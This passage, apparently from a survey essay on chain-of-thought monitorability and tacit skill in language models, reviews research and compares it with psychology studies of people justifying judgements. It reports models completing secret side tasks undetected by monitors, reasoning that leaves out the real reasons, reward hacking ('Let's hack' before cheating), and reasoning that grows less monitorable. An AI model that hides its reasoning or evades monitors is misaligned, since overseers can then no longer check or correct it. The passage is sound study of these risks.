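After the models were trained again with a guessed description of the reward, the monitor flagged 85% of the attempts that did what the reward favoured, up from 18%. During this training, half of the attempts had the description in the prompt, but the algorithm updated the model as if none of them had. Attempts that mentioned the rewarded behaviour tended to earn more, so the model learned to mention it even when the prompt did not include the description. When every attempt had the description, nearly all of them mentioned the behaviour,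 and training could not make the model mention it more.

Yan and Hewitt started again from the original model, so the new copy learned the behaviour and its description together. This is not quite articulation, which would mean teaching a copy that already had the tacit behaviour to describe it. A developer could use their method to prevent a skill from becoming tacit, if someone or something can guess what the reward favours.

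The method also had drawbacks. In the length task, one model went from exceeding the limit in every attempt to exceeding it in 45% of them. That is welcome when the behaviour is unwanted, but a useful skill might weaken in the same way. The monitor also raised more false alarms about properly trained models. The correct reward for comparing two equally popular answers favoured a tie. Its description included an instruction to aim for a tie regardless of the answers' quality, which the monitor flagged as suspicious.

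### When writing out the reasoning lowers accuracy

If some skill is tacit, making a model reason in words might interfere with it, just as describing a face can make people worse at recognising it. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues tested models on tasks where deliberation is known to worsen people's performance. In one task, the model saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether new strings followed them. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, was 36 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly.

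The gap is between two different models, so the written reasoning may not explain all of it. But several other models also did worse when they reasoned than when they answered directly. On some other tasks where thinking aloud makes people do worse, it did not lower the models' performance.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and someone would have to repeat the letter-string experiment with current models to find out whether they have the same weakness. Bürger and colleagues tested newer models on different tasks and found that writing out the reasoning greatly improved accuracy at diagnosing diseases and guessing athletes' sports. Those tasks might seem to suit quick recognition, so verbal reasoning evidently does not harm every skill that resembles intuition.

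More reasoning can also make a model less likely to acknowledge missing information. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning allowance from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of unfaithful answers rose slightly. With the larger allowance, it made up reasons for answering yes or no to some questions that it had declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller one.

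Even when writing out its reasoning makes a model more accurate, the words may not be responsible. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes an experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation, which it can apparently use without writing anything meaningful. In another study, 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

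Researchers disagree about how far such findings apply to the strongest models. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares the reasoning text to mumbling that jogs the memory, in which the words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought.

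Some evidence suggests that unstated skill is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalizing its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported lower monitorability for one of its newer models. Overseers can miss more of what a model does when it can do more without writing out its reasoning.

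### Teaching by example

An overseer can learn a network's tacit skill from its examples, without asking for an explanation, much as the medical students Polanyi described learned at the bedside.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to consistent choices of move. They kept patterns that were rare in human play and that another network could learn from examples, since a pattern no other network could learn was unlikely to help a person.

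Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. They received no verbal description of the patterns, and AlphaZero earned no reward for being understandable, so the experiment put no pressure on its skill.

Four players are too few to rule out practice or luck. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, and less expert players might not have learned from the same examples. The method suits chess because people can study a move's consequences on the board. With EchoNext, cardiologists could study pairs of similar ECGs that the network scores very differently, then test themselves on ECGs from new patients whose ultrasound results are known. If they improved, they would have learned some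 of the network's skill, perhaps without being able to put it into words.

This gives the overseer a second person with the tacit skill, who can look for cases where it fails, but not a derivation that someone without the skill could check.

### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach is to train a separate model to describe what happens inside the network. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of numbers representing the model's internal activity at some point and describes it in words. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers trained the pair with reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate reconstructions.

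The reward depends on how much information the description carries, so a description that only sounds plausible gets little reward. This resembles Christiano's proposal to score a text by how well it helps a reader predict something. Only the two copies receive the reward. The original model gets no reward for changing its methods or explanations, so the training selects neither for nor against its tacit skills.

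The descriptions became more informative during training. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the translator to look for things the model was not stating. They found cases where the model's internal activity represented the conversation as a test but its written output did not mention this. Other methods supported these findings. In a separate exercise, AI agents with the translator were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it.

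A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the reward does not require the text to be faithful or even readable. Two copies of the same model might come to use words in ways that only they can decode, like the summaries whose tone encoded an applicant's nationality. Some internal activity may also have no good description of any reasonable length. Its reconstruction would then be poor, which would at least show researchers that the text had left something out.

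Anthropic's researchers have also developed simpler tools, called lenses, that read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results in which an improved lens more reliably revealed the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. A lens can show that a model is using a familiar concept it hasn't mentioned, but it would be less useful for detecting a pattern that has no name.

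In December 2026 Lindsey reported that translating internal activity into text was proving feasible, and that Anthropic already ran monitors based on such tools on its deployed models. The team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools could also become less useful if a developer rewarded a model for internal activity that produced reassuring translations, because the model could learn to produce such activity while keeping the behaviour that worried the developer.

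## Measurements on released models

Most experiments on supervised reasoning use small models that researchers train for the purpose. Released models are much more capable, and anyone who can read their chains of thought can check whether the more accurate models write reasoning that is harder to follow. This comparison can't show whether supervision caused any difference, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training data, and developers publish little about their rewards. Many of these models learned mainly from rewards for right answers, so if their reasoning is hard to follow, one cause may be that nobody graded it.

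### How far a weaker model gets

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito gave 12 models with public parameters the same 7,033 problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic, producing 84,396 chains of thought. They left out the leading closed models because the providers release only summaries of the chains of thought.

They cut chains of thought short at many points and had a much weaker model continue from each one. Transfer utility is the weaker model's accuracy averaged over all these points, from the first 2% of the text to all of it. If accuracy climbs steadily from 0 to 100% as the weaker model sees more of the text, transfer utility is about 50%. If accuracy stays at 0 until the last tenth of the text and then jumps to 100%, transfer utility is about 10%. In the second case, the text may contain a leap that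 the weaker model couldn't make.

More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, but the rank correlation was only −0.39, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, and ranked 11th in transfer utility. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, at 70% each, but ranked first and third in transfer utility.

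The −0.39 figure treats each model's results on each set of problems as a separate case. Ranking the 12 models by their overall averages instead gives about −0.17, and leaving out the two GPT-OSS models changes this to about +0.27. Much of the pattern may therefore come from how one company trained two related models.

Length is an obvious confound, since a longer chain of thought gives the weaker model more text to use. Length correlated with transfer utility at +0.68, but controlling for it barely changed the correlation between transfer utility and accuracy, leaving it at −0.37. A chain of thought that states the answer early would also score well, even if it explained nothing. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the text before the correct answer first appeared, the ranking stayed much the same.

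Other limits are harder to remove. The researchers measured transfer only on problems that all the large models solved, which excludes the hardest ones, where unstated skill might matter most. The weaker models had one to four billion parameters, and people may have trouble following different things than those models do. High transfer utility also doesn't establish faithfulness, because a derivation the large model didn't use can lead a weaker model to the right answer just as well as one it did.

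In mathematics, transfer utility helped predict whether a small model could judge the reasoning. The small model raised fewer false alarms about chains of thought from models with high transfer utility. In science, there was no such relation once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the small model lacked the knowledge to check the facts.

A process reward model's scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility on problems that every model solved. A developer who trained a model on those scores would not be rewarding steps for helping a weaker reader.

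### Strange text from DeepSeek-R1

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported more extreme cases. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases and random words in their reasoning, then gave perfectly coherent final responses. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and larger models wrote less legibly than smaller ones with the same kind of training. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the models were using the illegible text.

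R1's parameters are public, so many companies run the model for customers, each with its own settings. Another researcher reran Jose's code on R1 through a different company. In both experiments, R1 made three attempts at each of 100 difficult science questions without answer choices, and a language model scored the text for illegibility.

| | Original provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
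| Attempts scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly right. On the questions where the original text had been least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. The first company had probably been running R1 badly, which made both its text and its answers worse. Nobody could check this against DeepSeek's own service because it no longer offered R1.

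Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose also said that the scoring had counted some merely hard-to-follow text as illegible, though this seemed a smaller problem.

Jose still thought the models got some use out of the illegible text. The 53% loss is compatible with this, but it comes from comparing illegible reasoning with no further reasoning, not with a readable version. In a separate check with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jose found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness.

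### Shorthand or drift

Strange text could be a shorthand that helps a model think, in which case requiring ordinary language might make the model less capable. It could also be drift, a change in wording that persists because nothing in the reward corrects it. Removing the drift would then do little or no harm to the model's capability.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model trained with a length penalty, writes chains of thought that look like shorthand, losing verbs and spaces as they go on. But the abbreviations save few tokens and can even add some. In one puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. A passage in this style took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out.

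The model seems to be imitating people's hurried notes. It sometimes replaces a Chinese character with one that sounds the same but makes no sense in context, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically.

In its chain of thought, OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which don't look like notes a person would write. According to a researcher who studied o3 at different stages of training, the repeated words came mostly from later safety training, which included example chains of thought to imitate. Some words had already changed their meaning before that stage. If this account is right, training on example chains of thought made o3's reasoning harder to read.

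Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, approach the question mathematically. They define a model's language drift as

average over prompts of *D*(human text ‖ model's text)

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the model's probabilities predict what people would write. The text includes both the chain of thought and the answer. They prove that a reward for right answers allows unlimited drift, because the chain of thought can change in any way that leaves the answers alone. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples keeps drift below some limit.

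They prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that developers may be unable to improve monitorability without harming performance on the hardest tasks. But the theorem applies even if the chain of thought never changes. Suppose people answer a question correctly 70% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning they would. If the model is wrong once in 100 attempts, its drift is about 0.8. If it is wrong once in a million, its drift is about 3.5, although its written reasoning is the same.

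Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can lie entirely in the answers. They reply that ordinary human reasoning leads to wrong answers on problems people usually get wrong, so a model that writes such reasoning and then answers correctly has changed what the words mean. But the model could equally have a tacit skill and be writing a rationalization. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show how much reward a model would lose under a practical limit on drift.

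In their experiments, models drifted more when they had to learn new behaviour through rewards for answers than when they imitated examples. Separate training runs from the same starting model, on the same data, developed different wording. At least some of the wording therefore seems arbitrary, since the runs would have converged if one shorthand were best. Arbitrary wording can still be useful to the model that developed it.

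Replacing strange wording can show whether it matters. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes such a test on the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. Replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance in mathematics, so its choice of words doesn't appear to carry useful hidden information in that subject. The test doesn't rule out skill that never appears in the text.

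### Longer reasoning and the monitorability tax

Readable text need not be monitorable, so OpenAI's researchers measured monitorability separately in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the 13 evaluations, which are of three kinds:

- The researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
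- Experts list the few ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- The monitor predicts a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The second kind comes closest to testing for tacit competence, but it can detect only methods that experts know and have listed, so it would miss a method that has no name.

Monitors that read the chains of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Most leading models were fairly monitorable, although monitorability was very low on one test of whether models flatter users.

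OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. The company cautions that these are only two runs and that much longer training could have a different effect.

To study the effect of size, the researchers trained a family of models, varying the compute used in initial training by a factor of up to about 100. A larger model can do more computation between one word and the next, so it may need to write less down. They found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could come close to the capability of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

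OpenAI calls the disadvantage of this choice a monitorability tax. It is mainly extra computation, whereas the legibility tax is a loss of accuracy. In the reported comparisons, though, the smaller model was also slightly less capable. Each model in the family was trained only once, and one departed noticeably from the trend. The researchers measured capability only in mathematics, science and programming, so the tradeoff might be worse in other areas.

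A developer who uses a smaller model that writes out more reasoning doesn't have to reward any particular reasoning, so this choice creates no direct pressure against tacit skill. But it may still exclude some tacit skill. If only the larger model can recognise a faint pattern at once, the smaller one might not make up for that however much it writes.

Newer models make the results on reinforcement learning look less reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted in Davies and Bearman's 2026 survey of developers' disclosures, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). OpenAI also said the model can do many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its chain of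 thought was legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation.

The disclosures don't establish why monitorability fell. Press reports suggest that Astra passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, which would let it reason more before writing each word, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the reports are right, Astra's designers gave it more room for unstated skill, and its stated reasoning could have become less informative without anyone penalising it.

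### Whether models can choose what to reveal

A model that rationalizes deliberately has to control its chain of thought to keep its real reasons out of the text while it works. In 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. The tasks pair ordinary problems with instructions about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain relevant words, writing only in lower case or adding a given word to every sentence.

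The leading models that the researchers tested followed the instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of their chains of thought. Models often wrote that they were failing to comply and then kept failing. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both lowered scores. One small model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

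These scores make it less likely that the models invent reasons on purpose in a long chain of thought. They are weaker evidence against habitual rationalization, because most of the instructions asked for something unusual, whereas a model would tend to write a textbook explanation anyway. Claude needed no special control to describe carrying the 1 when it had added in another way. The scores also measure control over the chain of thought, and a model may have much better control over a finished solution.

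Models may be getting better at controlling their stated reasoning. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long chains of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. OpenAI plans to report its own measure of this control with future models as an early warning.

### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

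Developers have also rewarded reasoning unintentionally. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the models' reasoning.

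*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also describes an earlier error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than one in 10,000 samples, mostly near the end of training. An older model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether staff should avoid this. Redwood estimates that a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the latest error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

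OpenAI found a similar problem when it built a system to scan past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that could not, and found no clear difference in their rewards. The model's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the error and got a similar score.

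Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company's conclusion that the damage was probably small. But the reviewer notes that both checks could miss a rare effect. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those attempts. The average reward would hardly change, yet over a very long training run the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer thinks it plausible but unlikely, perhaps a 3% chance, that the training suppressed something of this kind.

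OpenAI had also deliberately graded chains of thought in smaller experiments and found that this did not change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples to grading than the training of any affected model did. Redwood Research considers this good evidence about those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but notes that other properties might change at a different rate.

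These accidents provide a poor comparison between supervised and unsupervised reasoning in released models. A grader that can see the chain of thought need not reward it, so the 8% figure is the share of training exposed to possible pressure, not the strength of that pressure. A developer could measure the pressure by changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes, a test Redwood Research proposes for finding such errors. The investigations also focused mainly on hidden misbehaviour and did not establish whether the models lost tacit skill or invented more reasons.

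### Leaving the chain of thought ungraded

OpenAI has committed to putting no direct optimization pressure on its leading models' chains of thought, because it wants the models to have no reason to hide what they are doing there. It found that some models openly wrote "Let's hack" before cheating. Anthropic also avoids grading chains of thought in reinforcement learning, though it has done so by mistake, and it has used filters that read them to select some examples for its models to imitate.

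This practice gives up a possible means of control. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that process supervision could make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

Leaving the reasoning text ungraded also removes a reason for it to stay readable. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, models rewarded only for right answers got better at manipulating matrices by taking shortcuts. Their chains of thought often shrank to general plans that left out the intermediate results a reader would need.

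If its chain of thought isn't graded, a model has no incentive to invent reasons. But as in the worked example where the text had no weight in the reward, the model does slightly better by not putting a skill into words if the description would leave out part of it. An overseer who wants a description of the skill has to get it some other way.

Leaving the text ungraded also doesn't isolate it from every reward. Models often learn from the transcripts of older models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its early models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models may have inherited that style. Rewards for finished answers can also affect the chain of thought, especially if a model treats both as the same kind of writing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, largely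 because of such indirect pressure rather than the accidents. If so, the greater legibility that Jose found in Claude models may partly reflect training that made their reasoning look presentable.

Developers can recover some of what a model's stated reasoning omits by asking the model about it afterwards. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint, with their original reasoning still in view. Monitors improved when they could read the new chains of thought, especially if the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. They improved less when they saw only the model's replies, because the replies revealed less than the new reasoning.

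## Studies of people who must justify their judgements

Released models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of supervision. In studies of people, psychologists can isolate the effect of having to explain a judgement by choosing at random who must do so. They have tried this with witnesses, jam tasters and forecasters, and some of those who had to explain did worse at the task.

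### Describing a face

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, tested face recognition, the skill Polanyi used as his example. People watched a video of a bank robbery and did an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Half then wrote a description of the robber, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. Of those who had listed states, 64% chose correctly, compared with 39% of those who had described him. The psychologists called this loss verbal overshadowing.

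Later results were mixed. *Why do words hurt* lists similar losses in memory for colours, music and voices, but also some experiments that found no loss for faces. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) therefore organised a large preregistered replication with the original video and photographs. Their first protocol mistakenly had people describe the robber immediately after the video and wait 20 minutes before seeing the photographs. A participating laboratory noticed the error, and 22 of the 31 laboratories reran the experiment in the intended order.

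| Experiment | Description written | Correct after listing places | Correct after describing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes after the video | 64% | 39% |
| Replication, 22 laboratories | 20 minutes after the video | 54% | 38% |
| Original | Immediately, then a 10-minute wait | 71% | 49% |
| Replication, 31 laboratories | Immediately, then a 20-minute wait | 55% | 51% |

The loss was 16 percentage points with the delayed description (95% confidence interval 12 to 20), and every laboratory found a loss. With the immediate description, the loss was 4 points, and no single laboratory found a loss distinguishable from zero. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, accepts that luck in small samples could explain why the original losses were larger, but suspects that something else may also be involved.

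The replication cannot show whether people lose the memory of a face or only stop using it. Schooler suggests that describing a face may get people into the habit of comparing single features, which they then carry over to the photographs. If so, the harm to recognition should fade after a wait, as it did in the replication. But the people who waited before seeing the photographs had also described the robber while their memory was fresh, which could also explain the result.

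### Poorer recognition or more caution

The robber was always among the photographs in these experiments, so a missed robber could reflect either poorer recognition or more caution. Someone who has just struggled to describe a face may become reluctant to choose anybody, and would then miss the robber more often even if they recognised him just as well. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, separated the two explanations by showing some people only innocent men.

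In one of their experiments, each person saw a single photograph immediately after writing the description or listing countries. Describers correctly identified the robber 43% of the time, compared with 68% for those who listed countries. They also wrongly identified an innocent man less often (17% compared with 25%), so part of the drop in correct identifications was due to caution. But describers were also worse at telling the robber from an innocent man (AUC 0.70 compared with 0.77). When people wrote the description straight after the video, they became more cautious but were no worse at telling the men apart.

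At least one later experiment, with young and older adults, found only the extra caution, even after a delay. An overseer could similarly mistake a model's caution for a loss of ability, because a model that commits to fewer answers gets fewer right even if it recognises as much as before.

Wilson and colleagues also gave the descriptions to 128 students who had not seen the video and asked them to find the robber among eight photographs, where guessing would succeed about 13% of the time. Students who read an immediate description chose correctly 14% of the time, and those who read a delayed one only 3%. In another of the experiments, people who had written delayed descriptions themselves still picked the robber out of six photographs 38% of the time, so they had kept most of their ability to recognise him, although the descriptions conveyed almost none of it.

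The researchers found that delayed descriptions contained fewer of the details that set the robber apart. They suggest that people relied partly on their own vague descriptions when looking at the photographs.

Describing may do the most harm where people are most skilled. Fallshore and Schooler (1995), in *Verbal vulnerability of perceptual expertise*, found that describing a face impaired White participants' recognition of White faces, with which they had more experience, but not of African American faces. In all these experiments, the harm was to memory of one face. Nobody tested whether people became worse at recognising faces in general, which would be closer to a model losing a skill.

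### Reasons for liking a jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others explained their choice of university subject. The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who had. In a second study, with 243 students choosing courses, analysing reasons also moved them away from expert opinion.

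The jam tasters' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, so they seem to have based their ratings on those reasons rather than simply rationalizing the ratings afterwards. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) explain that people may think of a reason because it comes to mind easily, and that this reason may then change the attitude it was supposed to explain. In the earlier worked example, this would be a move from policy T, which recognises without giving reasons, to policy V, which reasons in words and is less accurate.

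The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* gives several reasons for caution. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their preferences, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes. In an early version, five students gave their reasons for each jam straight after tasting it, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. Five students are too few to settle anything, but the result suggests that the delay may have reduced the other students' agreement with the experts. The students may also have made their ratings fit their reasons because they expected someone to check.

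Expert opinion is also a debatable standard for judging jam, because a student who prefers a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake in the same sense as a witness who picks the wrong man.

The jam study became popular evidence that people decide better without thinking. In an experiment that prompted a stronger version of this idea, 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after a distracting task, compared with 25% after deliberation. According to The MIT Press Reader, many researchers could not reproduce this result, and a later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction. Giving reasons may sometimes spoil a judgement, but that does not mean people should leave it to their unconscious.

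### Answering for the process or the result

The witnesses and jam tasters only had to produce words, but employers also hold people responsible for what they say. Under process accountability, people expect to justify how they reached a judgement, and under outcome accountability they answer for how well it turned out. These closely parallel process and outcome supervision. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* observes that most real systems mix the two.

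In an early comparison, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that process accountability, which requires people to justify how they reach their judgements, did not make those judgements more accurate overall. In one experiment, it improved calibration, so people's stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. In another, it helped people discriminate between cases that turned out differently. But people who had to justify their process also used irrelevant information more often.

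In three studies, reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had people learn to estimate a number from several cues. People held accountable for their process made better judgements than people held accountable for their results when the cues simply added up, but not when the cues interacted.

Two tasks from a later experiment by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, show the difference. People estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four features, such as the length of the legs, each scored from 0 to 5. In the additive task, the rule was

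toxicity = 4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ + *x*₄

In the interacting task, it was

toxicity = (4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ + *x*₄ + 2*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃*x*₄) / 8.5

In the additive task, one more point on the first feature always adds 4. In the interacting task, it adds about 0.5 if the second and third features are 0, and about 6.4 if both are 5. Few people could work out such a rule, but people can remember bugs they have seen and judge a new one by its resemblance to them. De Langhe and colleagues argue that having to justify their process makes people weigh cues more carefully but does not improve judgement by resemblance.

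Hoffmann and colleagues expected a stronger effect. They thought people who had to justify their judgements would stop judging by resemblance and look for rules, and so do worse at the interacting task. Participants made 250 practice judgements and had to justify 20 of them, without knowing in advance which. They had to write each justification so that someone else could make the same judgement from it, and better justifications gave them a better chance of winning a €50 voucher.

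In the interacting task, people who had to justify their judgements had an average error of 6.2 on new bugs, compared with 5.5 for those who didn't. The researchers' analysis favoured no effect over a real one by more than five to one. About half of each group judged by resemblance. In the additive task, where justification should have helped, the average errors were 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without. The only clear effect was that justifying a judgement made people slightly less confident in it.

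Having to justify their judgements did not remove people's tacit skill or improve their explicit skill. The quality of their justifications was also almost unrelated to the accuracy of their judgements. An overseer who tried to pick the best judges by reading their explanations would have done little better than chance.

The pressure to justify judgements may have been too weak to change anything. People justified fewer than one judgement in ten, and every judgement earned points for accuracy. In the worked example, this would be a small weight on the text. Hoffmann and colleagues also suggest that the 2011 result could instead mean that answering for results made people's judgements worse, since De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability.

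Stronger scrutiny can impair learning. In *Choking Under Pressure* (2011), DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues filmed people who were learning to sort objects into categories. Filming slowed their learning when they had to combine several features in a way that is hard to put into words, but not when a simple rule was enough. The filmed learners seem to have abandoned their wordless approach more often to try explicit rules. They did not have to explain anything, so the harm came from being watched.

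In a forecasting tournament, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Over ten months, those who answered for accuracy forecast better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew. But those who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge that was more useful to others. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the reasoning group, and the knowledge they shared was more useful than the accuracy group's.

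The tournament gave people months to learn from results, whereas most laboratory experiments last an hour or two. That may be why rewarding results worked better in the tournament than in de Langhe and colleagues' additive tasks.

### Reasons found afterwards

None of these experiments measured how often people invented their reasons. The classic work on that is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

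Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have "little or no introspective access to higher order cognitive processes" (quoted in *Introspection illusion*). People can report what they feel or think, but they explain how they arrived at it using theories about what usually causes such choices. An outsider with the same theories would give the same explanation. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well, since any schoolteacher could have given it.

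Critics questioned the conclusion. *Introspection illusion* describes a review ten years later that found that the idea of a mental "process" was unclear and that unambiguous tests were hard to devise. Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far. The stockings example shows one difficulty. If shoppers looked from left to right and each pair seemed slightly nicer than the last, they would be telling the truth when they said they chose the nicest pair, even though they would not know why it seemed nicest.

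Newell and Shanks (2014) argue in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that many apparent cases of unconscious influence come from poor measures of what people know. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept the point about measurement but reply that a mind can easily have an ability without being able to report on it. Another commentator warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary moral judgement from the reasons people invent in hard or marginal cases. The same caution applies to language models, because a test that uses identical options or misleading hints may produce more invented reasons than ordinary work does.

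Managers, unlike the shoppers, may have something to gain from inventing reasons. In surveys that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes in *Risk Savvy* (2014), senior managers said about half of their important professional decisions were ultimately gut decisions. Many would not admit this in public. Some had employees or consultants find reasons afterwards, and others chose an option they thought was worse but could defend more easily.

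Blame can make the open use of intuition a manager's worst choice, even when intuition is the better guide. Suppose a manager's hunches are right 80% of the time and the standard analysis is right 70% of the time. A success is worth 1 to the manager, a failure with documented reasons 0, and a failure without any reasons −1, because the manager takes the blame. On average, following the analysis is worth 0.7, following a hunch openly is worth 0.6, and following a hunch and getting someone to supply reasons afterwards is worth 0.8.

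The surveys rely on what managers say about themselves, so they cannot show how often this happens or whether the hunches were good. Gigerenzer also did not vary how much the managers had to justify. The surveys do suggest that some people, unlike the shoppers, invent reasons knowingly.

What counts as a good reason also depends on the audience. *Do the Right Thing*, which simulates a meeting at an advertising agency, points out that agency researchers tend to answer to supervisors who like numbers, while creative staff answer to people who value empathy and personal judgement. Having to justify themselves can push each group further towards its own way of deciding. An overseer who accepted "it felt right" as a reason would not select against tacit skill, but would also learn nothing about it.

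### From people to models

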